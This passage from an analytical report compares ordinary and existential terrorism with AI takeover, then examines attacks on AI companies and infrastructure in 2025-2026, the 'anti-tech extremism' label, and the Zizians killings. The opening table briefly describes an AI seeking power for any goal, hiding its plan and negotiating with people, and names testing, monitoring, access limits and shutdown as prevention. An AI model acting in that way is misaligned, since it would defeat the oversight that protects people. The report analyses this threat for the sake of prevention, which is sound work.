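In an AI takeover, the agent would be the AI system itself, but Torres points out that it would still need tools, such as factories or weapons. People could try to deny it access to those tools.

| | Ordinary terrorism | Existential terrorism | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Political, religious or ideological change, usually for people who survive it | Extinction or collapse in a deliberate attack, but possibly something much narrower when the harm is unintended | Power as a means to almost any goal, with no need for ill will |
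| Audience | A government or the public | Perhaps God, nature or nobody, though unintended harm can begin with an ordinary message | None needed, and announcing the plan would warn people |
| Evidence available | Thousands of past attacks | Failed attempts, statements of intent and scenarios | Tests, smaller incidents and theoretical models |
| Room for negotiation | Some, if the demands are limited | Almost none with people who want everyone dead, more with saboteurs who have a specific grievance | Some, while each side has something the other wants and can trust its promises |
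| Suitable prevention | Policing, protection of likely targets and attention to grievances | Early detection of rare motives, control of dangerous technology and backups for protective measures | Testing and monitoring of AI systems, limits on their access and a reliable way to shut them down |

The evidence about both existential terrorism and AI takeover is poor, but researchers can improve it more easily for AI. They can put an AI system in a simulated company a thousand times and watch what it does. They can't do that with an apocalyptic sect, and studying the members of a previous sect would teach them only a limited amount about the next one.

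Prevention differs most in its timing. After an ordinary attack, governments can arrest the surviving attackers, repair the damage and protect the next target better. They can't count on being able to respond after an existential attack or a takeover, so most of the work has to be done beforehand. That is harder to justify to voters, because if prevention succeeds, they can't tell whether the threat was real.

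A person who released an unsafe AI system in the hope that it would kill everyone would belong in the last two columns. Intelligence officers might find him beforehand through what he wrote or whom he tried to recruit, and a company might stop him by limiting what one employee could do alone. Once the system was running, neither arresting him nor giving him what he wanted would stop it.

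## Attacks on AI companies, officials and infrastructure

Attacks on the AI industry have so far been ordinary terrorism or crime. Anarchists set fire to a data-centre building site in France and left part of Berlin without electricity. In the United States, somebody shot at a councillor's front door and somebody else threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's gate. Some officials now have a label, "anti-tech extremism", that could cover all of these attackers and perhaps people who simply don't want a data centre nearby.

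### What anti-technology extremists believe

In *War Against Technology* (2026), Mauro Lubrano looks for what anti-technology extremists with very different politics have in common. They see technology as one complex system that threatens humanity and the planet, feel that the catastrophe is close, and attack both people and infrastructure.

Anti-technology extremists see power stations, laboratories and telephones as parts of a single system, which helps to explain how they choose targets. In their view, reforming any part is pointless, and damaging any part is an attack on the whole. Their targets can therefore include both nanotechnologists and railway cables. Attacks on people follow the old anarchist idea of "propaganda of the deed", in which the attacker hopes that others will follow his example. Extremists who attack infrastructure hope to speed up the collapse of technological civilisation.

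Much of the theory comes from Theodore Kaczynski, who got his manifesto into the Washington Post in 1995 by offering to stop bombing. He argued that people can't control the industrial system and aren't suited to living in it, as Jordyn Abrams explains in *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published by GNET, a research network that studies how extremists use technology. At a panel in Washington in July 2026, Lubrano compared an anti-technology extremist who ignored Kaczynski to a communist who ignored Marx, according to The National's *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say* (2026). He thinks Kaczynski is more popular now than during his bombing campaign, and that many of the young people who share his quotations online know little about his crimes.

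Individualists Tending Towards the Wild, a network that attacks technology in the name of wild nature, appeared in Mexico in 2011. It killed a nanotechnology scientist that year, and in 2017 a parcel bomb arrived at the home of the head of Codelco, a Chilean mining company. The network claimed 48 attacks before its activity faded. The Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, has also been active since 2011, but it mostly attacks property rather than people. Lubrano counts at least 13 Vulkangruppe attacks on infrastructure such as railways and power lines. In 2024 the group stopped production at Tesla's factory in Grünheide for several days, which Tesla said cost it several hundred million euros.

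These groups belong to different movements. Many anarchists object to technology because they think it helps the state and a "techno-elite" control everyone else, while eco-fascists on the far right have their own reasons to attack telephone masts. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* warns officials against treating anti-tech extremism as a single ideology.

Lubrano's description also doesn't fit a person who fears only advanced AI. Such a person might love other technologies, such as trains, vaccines and video games, and want governments to stop a few companies from building one kind of software. Abrams deals with this by placing anti-technology violence on a scale, from anarcho-primitivists who want to destroy the entire industrial system to people who attack because of particular worries about AI. This is a reasonable way to organise research, but people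 at opposite ends may have little in common apart from some of their targets.

### The attacks since November 2025

In November 2025 an anarchist cell set fire to the construction site of an AI campus at an Equinix data centre in Meudon, near Paris. In a statement, the cell accused Equinix of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide, and alleged that the company works with the arms industry on AI for border control and for weapons used in Gaza.

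At the start of 2026 the Vulkangruppe attacked power cables in Berlin and cut off electricity to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses. The group said it wanted to disrupt the fossil fuel industry and the data centres that use large amounts of electricity for AI.

Lubrano describes further cases in early April. On 3 April Italian authorities arrested a 26-year-old in Rome for allegedly preparing acts of terrorism inspired by Kaczynski. He ran an Instagram account called Nature_Pilled, with more than 200,000 followers, and allegedly used it to encourage attacks. On 7 April anarchists used incendiary devices at the site of a new technology centre in Pisa and at electrical facilities around Bourges, in central France, that supply arms factories. Anarchist cells claimed both attacks and denounced the links between technology, research and war.

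The American cases that month were more personal. At about one in the morning on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son were asleep inside. The attacker left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". Five days earlier, a city commission had approved rezoning for a $500 million data centre in Gibson's district. He had publicly supported the project, while residents had opposed it because it would cause pollution and use water and electricity. The police called the shooting a targeted attack, but in late October Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) reported that they had arrested nobody. The attack on Altman's home happened four days after the shooting.

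The later incidents are harder to classify. In June American authorities foiled a plan to attack a mixed martial arts event at the White House. The Department of Justice listed opposition to AI data centres as one of several motives, according to The National. By early September vandals had destroyed more than 240 of Flock Safety's cameras, which use AI to read number plates. Exame also reports that white supremacists in Michigan and Texas had put up banners and stickers that combined opposition to data centres with hatred of Jews.

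Nobody knows whether attacks like these are becoming more common. Lubrano sees escalation, but he says no comprehensive database of anti-technology terrorism exists because researchers file the attacks under headings such as "anarchist" or "right-wing". He cites figures from Europol, the EU's police agency, which attributed 46% of terrorist attacks in Europe to left-wing and anarchist groups in 2023, 26% in 2024 and 36% in 2025. Those figures include failed and foiled attacks, and they don't show how many were related to technology. After the attack on Altman's home, journalists and scholars were also more likely to notice a burnt substation and connect it with AI.

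### The case against Daniel Moreno-Gama

Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, is accused of attacking Sam Altman's home with a firebomb. According to Courthouse News, state prosecutors say he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and brought a gun, a knife and a list of targets. The firebomb hit a security gate, and guards quickly put out the fire. SFist (2026) reports that nobody was hurt there or at OpenAI's headquarters, where prosecutors say he went next.

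He was allegedly carrying a document he had written, titled "Your Last Warning". According to Exame, it called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, and presented the attack as proof of his commitment. Lubrano quotes a sentence in which he allegedly said he had to "lead by example and show that I am fully sincere". If the document is genuine, the attack was propaganda of the deed. Killing Altman would have left OpenAI with thousands of employees and all its models, so the plan made sense mainly as an example to others.

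Moreno-Gama has pleaded not guilty to the state charges, which include two counts of attempted murder, and to federal explosives charges. In April his public defender, Diamond Ward, called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). At the July hearing where his lawyer said he had been psychotic, the court heard that his diagnosis could qualify him for diversion, which allows treatment instead of prosecution. The defence was not requesting diversion at the time. The judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, ABC7 San Francisco reported. Exame's account from late October still describes him as an accused man who denies the charges.

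In June the police were looking for a possible accomplice. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that a young woman called the suspect's hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout for him. The call is weak evidence of a conspiracy, since a friend who knew nothing about the plan might have made it.

He also had a slight connection with PauseAI, a campaign group that wants to halt development of the most powerful AI systems. The group said he had joined its Discord forum about two years earlier and posted about 34 messages. According to Fortune (2026), it said that none of them explicitly called for violence and that one was "ambiguous". He had no role in the group. Lubrano reports that he had elsewhere called for "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the health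 insurance executive Brian Thompson in December 2024.

If Moreno-Gama did what prosecutors say, his beliefs and his illness could both have contributed. A psychotic man can still choose a target because of a real controversy he has read about. But the worse his condition was, the less his case shows about how people who fear extinction normally behave. Altman suggested that a critical profile of him in The New Yorker that week may have played a part. Within hours of the attack on his home, he also wrote that "the fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

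### Few of the attacks came from fear of extinction

The motives look very different when the cases are side by side:

| Date | Attack or alleged plot | Motive claimed or alleged |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Data-centre building site, Meudon | Surveillance and war |
| January 2026 | Power cables, Berlin | Fossil fuels and the energy that AI uses |
| 3 April | Alleged preparations, Rome | Destruction of technological society |
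| 6 April | Ron Gibson's home, Indianapolis | A local data centre |
| 7 April | Technology centre, Pisa | Links between research and war |
| 7 April | Electrical facilities around Bourges | Arms factories |
| 10 April | Sam Altman's home and OpenAI's headquarters, San Francisco | Human extinction caused by AI |
| June | Event at the White House | Data centres, among other things |

Only one of the eight cases clearly stems from the fear that AI will end humanity. The Vulkangruppe and the man arrested in Rome may also have believed that technology threatens human life, but they had in mind the existing industrial system, so their view didn't depend on anyone ever building a superintelligence.

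People's motives affect what could satisfy them. A resident who objects to a data centre might be content if the company built it somewhere else. Someone who fears superintelligence might accept a treaty that stopped only the most advanced projects, but an anarcho-primitivist would consider either concession trivial.

Anger about jobs appears more often in threats than in attacks. The Soufan Center (2025), a security research organisation, found that calls to destroy data centres before they destroy people's livelihoods were among the most common themes in hostile online discussions. It also mentions that demonstrators in Nepal burned a data centre in Kathmandu and disrupted internet access across the country, but they were protesting over wider grievances and the data centre had nothing to do with AI. Millions of people worry about losing their jobs to AI, but none of the eight cases in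 the table was motivated by that worry.

Eight cases are too few to support firm conclusions, and the table records what attackers said or what prosecutors alleged. In the Indianapolis case, the only evidence of a motive is three words on a note.

### The accountability gap

In April 2026 Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, of the Royal Military College of Canada, looked beyond terrorists' use of AI and asked how the technology might change the conditions that lead people to political violence. He divides the grievances it could cause into three domains:

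- **The economic order.** AI takes people's jobs and makes a few companies very rich, while the towns that host data centres put up with higher electricity prices and water shortages.
- **State and institutional power.** Governments fail to regulate AI, or use it themselves for surveillance and war. Veilleux-Lepage puts fear of extinction here too, because people who feel it often doubt that governments will act in time.
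- **The social and personal fabric.** People lose their sense of community or identity, or an AI system harms them or someone they love. His examples include the suicide of a 14-year-old who had talked to a chatbot for a long time.

He thinks an accountability gap connects the three. Suppose a computer system refuses a woman's claim for disability benefits. The programmers designed it months earlier and had never heard of her, the official who sends the letter didn't make the decision, and the minister didn't know about it. The theory then goes like this:

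1. An AI system harms somebody, or she believes that it has.
2. So many people and programs had a part in it that nobody seems to have made the decision.
3. She can't find a court, regulator or employer that will put it right.
4. Her anger turns to people and things she can see, such as a chief executive, a local councillor or a data centre.

AI is spreading faster than institutions can create ways for people to complain about it, which makes all of this worse. As executives hire more guards, Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to move on to researchers and local officials, who have less protection.

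One objection is that hundreds of millions of people have grievances like these, and only a handful have attacked anyone. He replies that grievance is necessary for such violence but not sufficient. This is a fair answer, but it makes the theory hard to refute. The three domains are so wide that almost any attack connected with AI would fit one of them. The accountability gap is more specific, so the recent cases are a better test of it.

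The fire at Meudon fits fairly well. The attackers blamed a long chain of armies, arms companies and software for deaths in Gaza, and they attacked a building they could reach in that alleged chain. But anarchists such as the Vulkangruppe, which began in 2011, were sabotaging infrastructure for much the same reasons long before accountability for algorithms became a widespread concern.

The shots at Gibson's home fit the prediction about targets, because a local official is visible and easy to find. They don't show a gap, though, because Gibson had publicly supported the data centre and anyone who opposed it knew which politician to blame. The shooting also happened four days before the attack on Altman's home, so the order of events doesn't support the idea that attackers move on to softer targets. Executives may already have had better security after Thompson's death, but nobody knows who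 fired the shots or whether that person had considered attacking an executive.

Fear of extinction fits the accountability gap worst. The harm hasn't happened yet, so nobody is trying to work out who caused it, and anyone who thinks OpenAI is endangering humanity has an obvious person to blame in its chief executive. Veilleux-Lepage also expects people with this fear to choose targets where an attack would delay the technology, but the document attributed to Moreno-Gama presents the attack on Altman as an example to others.

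Another of Veilleux-Lepage's explanations may fit better here. He told the panel in Washington that "AI evangelism", by which he means technology executives' talk of AI as inevitable and certain to change everything, makes people desperate, according to The National. An executive who tells the public that he is transforming the world claims responsibility for the change, so people who dread it know whom to blame. Whether people who warn about extinction have a similar effect is a separate dispute.

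A better test of the gap would be a case in which someone was harmed by an automated decision, couldn't find out who was responsible, and attacked someone uninvolved. None of the eight cases fits that description. Veilleux-Lepage also discusses a warehouse worker whom prosecutors accuse of burning down a distribution centre in Ontario, California, in April 2026. His case doesn't fit either, because he complained about his pay without mentioning AI, and workers can usually tell who sets their pay.

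He advises closing the gap by making identifiable people responsible for what AI systems do and giving others a way to challenge the results. The woman who lost her benefits deserves an appeal whether or not the theory is right. The advice is less certain to prevent violence, because a law that identifies the responsible official also gives an angry person someone to blame. The appeal is probably the part that would reduce the risk of violence, since someone who expects a fair hearing has less reason to attack anyone.

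### Whether AI will become a terrorist cause

*Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (McCabe, 2026), an analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, counts both the shooting in Indianapolis and the attack on Altman's home as terrorism. Exame reports that it defines terrorism as violence by non-state actors who intend to kill and who want to advance a political goal by intimidating or coercing a wider audience. The analysis found no link between the two attacks, no organisation behind them, and no sign that attackers acting alone were inspiring one another. It concluded that the attacks show anti-AI terrorism is possible but do not show that a new wave has begun.

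Intent is still uncertain in both cases. Nobody has identified the gunman in Indianapolis, and Moreno-Gama's lawyers deny that he attempted murder.

CSIS seems to disagree with Lubrano, who describes anti-technology extremism as an "emerging driver of terrorism and political violence". They differ partly in what they count. CSIS looked mainly at the United States and required an intention to kill, which would probably exclude the fire at Meudon and the sabotage in Berlin. START's rule for its database would probably include both, because the attackers had political goals and published statements for a wide audience. Lubrano also accepts that the attacks aren't a coordinated campaign, and sees separate groups and individuals converging on similar targets.

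Lubrano and CSIS differ more on imitation. Lubrano thinks the killing of Brian Thompson influenced the person who attacked Altman's home, and that this attack could inspire others. His evidence is the suspect's alleged remark about "Luigi'ing" executives. Even if he is right, Thompson's killing arose from a dispute about health insurance, so CSIS could still be correct that no attack over AI has yet led to another.

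According to Exame, CSIS would change its assessment if it saw attackers coordinating, copying each other's methods or winning open support in extremist communities. It would also worry if more people came to believe that protests and elections can't stop AI. It cites the African National Congress, whose members took up sabotage in 1961 after police attacked protesters at Sharpeville and the government banned the organisation.

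South Africa is an extreme comparison, because most of its people couldn't vote, whereas American opponents of data centres can vote and often succeed. Veilleux-Lepage cites a count by Data Center Watch of $98 billion in projects blocked or delayed between March and June 2025. People who fear extinction have had less success, since no town council can stop a company from training a model elsewhere. If political failure does push people towards violence, those who fear extinction may be more likely to turn to it than the larger number who object to data centres.

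CSIS found other reasons to doubt that violence will spread. The campaign against nuclear power during the Cold War was mostly peaceful, although the Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century, destroyed machines that threatened their pay. Opponents of AI also object to very different things, which makes them hard to unite behind one cause. Political parties and campaign groups have already taken up many of their concerns.

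Abrams is more worried about what people read online. She distinguishes extremists whose aim is to destroy technology from those who add hostility to technology to an existing cause. The white supremacists behind the banners in Michigan and Texas belong to the second group. She argues that anti-technology posts could lead readers towards violence against technology, or into another extremist group that exploits the same anger.

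Her evidence can show that this is possible, but not how often it happens. She relies on selected cases and on research that found a robust association between fear of technology and support for political violence among American adults. That association doesn't establish which came first, and someone who already distrusts every institution might well report both. Supporting violence in a survey is also very different from committing it. If the allegations in Rome are true, more than 200,000 people followed an account that encouraged attacks, and the great majority of them presumably didn't carry any out.

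### The "anti-tech extremism" label

American law enforcement has begun to treat opposition to technology as a category of threat. *US law enforcement warns of "anti-tech extremism" as AI hatred grows* reports that the magazine WIRED obtained unpublished police and intelligence documents that use the term. In one, a New York intelligence and counter-terrorism bureau predicted that AI might lead within five years to "large-scale protests that devolve into civil unrest and anti-tech violent extremist activity".

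WIRED had more than 1,000 pages from the Department of Homeland Security, the FBI and regional fusion centres, where local and federal agencies share intelligence. It called the new category "worryingly broad", in a passage quoted by The New American's *Feds Targeting “Anti-Tech Extremism” as AI Backlash Spreads*. Under the New York prediction, for example, a large protest is an early stage of terrorism, so an officer who took it literally would have a reason to watch every march against a data centre.

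More Perfect Union, a non-profit journalism group, appears in intelligence reports because it covered the local effects of a data centre in Georgia, according to Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism*. Spencer Reynolds of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, sees such reports as part of a long tradition of official suspicion of protest. Police can mention a group in a report without regarding it as terrorist, so these mentions don't establish the claim in the article's title. But journalists who learn that police have written about their work may reasonably decide to do less of it.

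AlterNet's *Americans are fighting rapid technological change — with violence* reports that major AI companies are hiring experts in national security and counter-terrorism. These experts might protect staff or stop terrorists from misusing a model, so the hiring isn't evidence that the companies monitor activists. But if a company did monitor its critics, it would be tempted to treat people who threaten its business like people who threaten its employees.

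Lubrano and Veilleux-Lepage warn against confusing organised opposition with extremism. They fear that heavy surveillance would convince peaceful critics that nobody will listen, and so push a few towards violence. According to The National, Veilleux-Lepage adds that technology executives too often describe regulation as a concession to extremists. By that reasoning, one attack could discredit any law the attacker favoured.

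The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* proposes that analysts look for signs of intent instead of opposition to AI, namely a specific target, reconnaissance, the capability to attack and steps towards an attack. A march against a data centre has a target but normally none of the other signs, and writing that AI will probably kill everyone shows none of the four.

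Moreno-Gama's alleged conduct shows both the value and the limits of this approach. Neither his writing about extinction nor 34 forum messages without an explicit call to violence would have met the test. A list of executives' home addresses, carried by someone who had travelled to the city where one of them lived, would easily have met it, but such signs usually appear late and in private. His alleged call to kill executives might have justified a closer look because it advocated murder, regardless of his beliefs about AI.

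Officials can also protect likely targets without investigating anyone's opinions. Lubrano recommends backup systems, so that one damaged cable doesn't cut off a whole district, and better security for company staff. Local politicians probably need more help than executives, who can pay for guards. The Soufan Center (2026) finds that some of the most threatening language online accompanies local decisions about new data centres. The dates of those decisions are usually public, so police can plan protection around them. The shots at Gibson's door came five days after a zoning vote that residents had openly opposed. A police car outside his house that week might have deterred the gunman.

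## The Zizians

This report uses "Zizians" for the people whom police and reporters link to Jack LaSota, a computer engineer known as Ziz. Outsiders coined the name. LaSota, a transgender woman, rejects it and denies that she and her friends formed a cult, according to WTOP News' *A member of the cultlike Zizians group is charged in the killings* (2026). Her friends deny being a group with a leader. Some headlines call the Zizians an AI cult, and they mostly met through circles concerned with the dangers of AI, but none of the six deaths linked to them happened in an attack on an AI company. Many of them face no charge over any death.

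### The break with the rationalists

LaSota moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in the 2010s, hoping to join the rationalists, who try to reason more clearly and often worry about AI, and the effective altruists, who look for the most useful ways to do good. Housing was expensive, so in 2017 she began gathering people to live on boats, including an old tugboat they sailed down from Alaska.

She soon fell out with two organisations at the centre of this world. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) studies how to make advanced AI safe, and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) runs workshops on reasoning. LaSota and her friends accused them of discriminating against trans women, misusing donations and ignoring animals in their plans for AI. CFAR's staff were uneasy about her ideas and behaviour. Anna Salamon, one of its founders, tried to keep LaSota out of a training programme,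 but a committee overruled Salamon. CFAR stopped inviting LaSota after other staff complained.

In November 2019 LaSota and three others protested in masks and robes outside a CFAR retreat in Sonoma County. After an emergency call, police wrongly believed the protesters had weapons, sent a large force and arrested all four. The protesters blamed CFAR for the false report. An anonymous rationalist then published a warning that called them a cult and coined the name "Zizians". One of the four, who pleaded no contest to minor charges in 2026, says they broke with the others in 2022, before the first of the six deaths.

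After giving up the boats, some of the group moved into trailers and trucks on land in Vallejo, north-east of San Francisco. The land's owner, Curtis Lind, had kept a boat in the same harbour. The tenants allegedly stopped paying rent during the pandemic, and Lind sued them. He started carrying a pistol after one of them allegedly brandished a knife at him.

### Six deaths

Press reports up to late November 2026 mention no conviction for any of the deaths.

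| Place and date | Who died | Who is charged with murder | Where the case stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vallejo, California, 15 November 2022 | Emma Borhanian | Suri Dao and Alexander Leatham | Trial due in January 2027 |
| Chester Heights, Pennsylvania, 31 December 2022 | Richard and Rita Zajko | Their daughter, Michelle Zajko | Charged in June 2026; she denies killing them |
| Vallejo, 17 January 2025 | Curtis Lind | Maximilian Snyder | No trial reported |
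| Coventry, Vermont, 20 January 2025 | David Maland and Ophelia Bauckholt | Teresa Youngblut, over Maland's death | She pleads not guilty; prosecutors seek the death penalty |

Two of the dead, Borhanian and Bauckholt, were associates of LaSota, and neither was killed by another member. Lind, who was 80, said that several people attacked him when he came to fix a water leak in November 2022. They stabbed him dozens of times and blinded him in one eye. He shot two of them, killing Borhanian. Prosecutors charged two others with Borhanian's murder because, they argue, the attack provoked the shooting. Lind was due to give evidence in the murder case when somebody stabbed him to death outside his property in January 2025. Prosecutors allege that Snyder, a 22-year-old data scientist, killed him to stop him from testifying. *Ziz cult members appear in court*, by the newsletter writer apdillon,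 who is hostile to the group, names Snyder and the two people charged with Borhanian's murder.

Michelle Zajko became estranged from her parents in 2022, the year she got to know LaSota. On New Year's Eve, which was also her birthday, her mother texted her an apology and got no answer. Hours later, a neighbour's camera recorded two people arriving at the house and a voice shouting "Mom!" District Attorney Tanner Rouse says shell casings from the scene match others found behind Zajko's home in Vermont. According to PhillyVoice's *Woman with ties to Zizians, a cultlike extremist group, charged with killing* (2026), investigators also recovered a list in which she reviewed mistakes, such as leaving the casings behind.

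Rouse nevertheless admitted, "We don't have a smoking gun," and said he didn't know who had been with Zajko, according to WHYY's *Delco DA charges woman allegedly tied to extremist Zizian group with murder*. Zajko has suggested in court filings that her father killed her mother and then himself. The medical examiner ruled both deaths homicides, according to FOX 29's *Delaware County woman charged in 2022 New Years Eve shooting of parents* (2026). Authorities have not released a motive.

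In Vermont, a hotel worker told police about two guests in black tactical clothing, one of them carrying a gun. They were Youngblut and Bauckholt, a German mathematician who had worked on Wall Street. Agents watched them for several days before Maland, a Border Patrol agent, stopped their car. Prosecutors say Youngblut opened fire, and another agent shot back, wounding her and killing Bauckholt. Her lawyer argues that the official reason for the stop was false because a colleague had ordered Maland to find a pretext (Keays, 2026, *‘Substantial concerns’*). If he is right, other parts of the official account may be unreliable too, but this wouldn't show who fired first. In September 2026 the court held its first hearing in more than a year. The judge was worried about how slowly prosecutors were sharing evidence and set another hearing for 23 November (Keays, 2026, *‘If you can’t do it, I’ll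 do it’*).

Nobody has charged LaSota over any of the deaths. Police questioning Zajko in January 2023 found LaSota at the same hotel and charged her with obstructing the investigation. She got bail and later stopped coming to court. In February 2025 police arrested her, Zajko and a third associate, Daniel Blank, who were living in trucks on private land in Maryland. LaSota denies a federal charge of possessing guns while a fugitive, which carries up to 15 years in prison. She will represent herself at trial, according to *Alleged Zizian cult leader will represent self in Maryland federal prosecution* (Fenton, 2026). On 24 November 2026 a judge refused to release her, calling her a danger and a flight risk, according to *Judge denies trans death cult leader's release* (Ngo), a report openly hostile to her. Zajko also faces a federal charge of lying to a dealer to buy a gun used in the Vermont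 shooting.

### What the group is said to believe

Most of what is known about the group's beliefs comes from LaSota's blog and from people who knew her, so it isn't clear how many of the accused shared them. LaSota agreed with many rationalists that advanced AI might determine the future of everyone alive. She also thought eating meat was a terrible crime and any AI that served only humans would be a disaster for animals, so she saw MIRI's neglect of animals as a betrayal and not just a difference in priorities.

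LaSota also theorized that the two halves of a person's brain can have different genders and opposed values, so that one half might be good and the other evil. She promoted trying to put one half to sleep at a time. Dolphins can do this, but there is no good evidence that people can learn to, and in practice it meant going without sleep. An anonymous rationalist blamed the practice for a member's suicide in 2018. LaSota replied that the member had done it incorrectly.

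The belief with the clearest connection to violence is an interpretation of decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Under causal decision theory, an agent compares what each option would cause from now on, so it should usually pay a blackmailer who demands $1,000 and can do $100,000 of damage. Under timeless decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in 2010, an agent follows the policy it would be best for others to predict, so refusing can be the better choice even after the threat arrives. Roko's basilisk relies on this kind of view.

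The Zizians reportedly took this to mean that they must resist any wrong with all their strength. Their reasoning can be reconstructed like this:

1. People make threats because they expect others to give in.
2. If they knew that someone would never give in, whatever the cost, they wouldn't threaten that person.
3. So a rational person never gives in.
4. Rent demands, evictions and police orders are all threats.
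5. So a rational person resists them by any means, including violence.

### Why refusal doesn't require escalation

As with any policy of refusing threats, the second step holds only for opponents who know about the policy and believe it. Let *c* be the cost of giving in, *L* the cost of a fight, and *k* the share of opponents who know and believe that the person will fight. Suppose that all of them back off, and that the rest make their demands anyway. Someone who always gives in then loses *c* each time. Someone who always fights loses (1 − *k*) × *L* on average, which is less only if

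*k* > 1 − *c*/*L*.

If a fight is 100 times as bad as giving in, more than 99% of opponents must know about the policy and believe it. Prison or death could easily be 100 times as bad as a rent bill. If the person will fight "whatever the cost", *L* has no upper limit, so *k* must be arbitrarily close to certainty.

Even this assumes too much in the policy's favor, since not everyone who believes it will back off. Police who expect violence bring more officers, and in Sonoma County the mistaken belief that the protesters were armed led to a larger response. Lind had some warning that the people on his land might fight, so he armed himself. Maland was apparently acting on a colleague's order, and there is no sign that he knew what the people in the car believed about decision theory.

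The last two steps don't follow from timeless decision theory. A demand for rent that a tenant agreed to pay isn't blackmail, and a court order gives the tenant a chance to argue. Someone can also refuse a demand without attacking the person who makes it, as a blackmail victim does by not paying. Violent retaliation needs a separate argument that it would prevent enough future harm to justify the violence, and the rule "never give in" doesn't provide that argument.

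The policy also works badly when both sides adopt it. Lind could also have seen an unpaid bill and a knife as threats and decided never to give in. The two sides would then have fought until one was dead or in prison. Under timeless decision theory, agents consider what happens when others reason as they do, so they have a reason to reject a rule that turns disputes into fights like this.

None of this shows that the theory led anyone to kill. The accused have not cited it as a reason in the court filings that reporters describe, and prosecutors don't need it to explain why somebody might kill a witness.

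### What might explain the violence

Ordinary conflicts explain several of the cases fairly well, but not fully. The first attack on Lind followed a dispute over rent, though most rent disputes don't lead to violence. Prosecutors say the second attack was meant to keep him from testifying. The Zajkos had quarrelled with their daughter, but nobody has shown that this was why they died.

Ideology may have made compromise harder. If a tenant thinks that eviction is tyranny and that the future of all sentient life depends on her work, moving out could seem like a moral failure. But many people are vegans, anarchists or worried about AI without hurting anyone, and the killings didn't help animals or make AI safer. The fear that AI will end humanity explains the least, since no victim outside the group was targeted because of AI. Some hostile writers emphasise that most of the group are transgender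 or non-binary. Their gender identity doesn't explain the killings, though it may help to explain why they felt mistreated and relied on each other.

Isolation probably made the other problems worse. A CFAR employee said that LaSota looked for clever trans women who were vulnerable and isolated. Bauckholt and Youngblut had both stopped speaking to friends before the Vermont shooting. Members without outside friends had fewer people to challenge the belief that a rent dispute was a battle between good and evil. The deaths may also have led to further grievances, since Zajko and LaSota reportedly became close through grief over Borhanian and a wish for justice. It is harder to say how much LaSota directed anyone. The group was spread across several states, and prosecutors haven't accused her of ordering a killing.

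Mental illness may have contributed, but the evidence is limited. LaSota's lawyer asked for a competency evaluation in 2026 because LaSota couldn't follow the proceedings and had accused the judge of belonging to an organised crime ring. LaSota says she is sane, and the judge has since let her represent herself. A defendant in the 2022 Vallejo case was unfit for trial for a time. Competency concerns whether a defendant can take part in a trial now, so it is weak evidence of what they were thinking years earlier. Lack of sleep could have made any existing illness worse.

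The most plausible explanation is that ordinary disputes turned violent because the group was small and isolated, and its beliefs made backing down seem shameful. This fits the Vallejo attacks better than the Pennsylvania killings, where the motive is unknown. The Vermont shooting may have resulted mainly from a few seconds of panic.

### The rationalists and their critics

Many rationalists say they recognised LaSota as dangerous and tried to keep her away. They can point to CFAR's decision to exclude her and to the public warning, which came three years before the first killing. Salamon has compared the group's beliefs to those of a doomsday cult. After his arrest, Snyder dictated a letter addressed to Yudkowsky, calling himself a former follower. Yudkowsky refused to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime."

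Critics reply that LaSota learned many of her ideas from the rationalists. She avidly read LessWrong and Yudkowsky's fiction, which promotes "heroic responsibility", the idea that a person must make sure things turn out well and can't leave this to others. Combined with the belief that AI might soon kill everyone, this idea could put unbearable pressure on a vulnerable person. In 2025, the San Francisco Chronicle reported that there had been a series of psychiatric crises among people who feared AI before the killings.

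Both accounts are partly right. The rationalists did warn people about LaSota, but excluding her left her free to recruit people at the edges of their community, where nobody was responsible for looking after them. She did take ideas from the rationalists, as the critics say, but the leading rationalists rejected the step from those ideas to violence.

### Neither terrorism nor an AI cult

The deaths don't fit the definition of terrorism on the evidence so far. WTOP News' *Judge allows members of Zizians group to work together on defense* (2026) reports that police and prosecutors have called the Zizians an "extremist group", but a crime isn't terrorism just because the person who committed it holds extremist beliefs. All of these killings fell outside the laws of war, so to count under START's rule each would also need either a political, economic, religious or social goal or a message to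 a wider audience. A rent dispute doesn't meet the economic criterion, because START means broad economic change, not personal gain. Snyder's letter came after Lind's death and isn't evidence that the killing was meant to send a message. The Vermont shooting began when an agent stopped a car.

The case would look much more like terrorism if, for example, evidence at trial showed that somebody killed Lind to frighten landlords in general.

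The label "anti-technology extremism" fits even less well, because the Zizians weren't trying to bring down technology. They included programmers and data scientists and called themselves transhumanists, people who want to use technology to improve or transcend the human body. They disagreed with other rationalists about whom a powerful AI should serve. Their only known action against an organisation linked to AI safety was the 2019 protest, in which nobody died.

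Journalists have a reason to mention AI. The killing of a landlord before a trial is a local story, but a shootout involving people who wanted to save the world from AI is likely to interest readers everywhere. A Times of India headline in July 2025 referred to LaSota's "AI cult", which could give the false impression that members worshipped AI. The Associated Press is more careful, calling the group "cultlike" and listing AI among the subjects of its beliefs, after veganism, animal rights and gender identity.

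## Does belief in extinction by AI justify violence?

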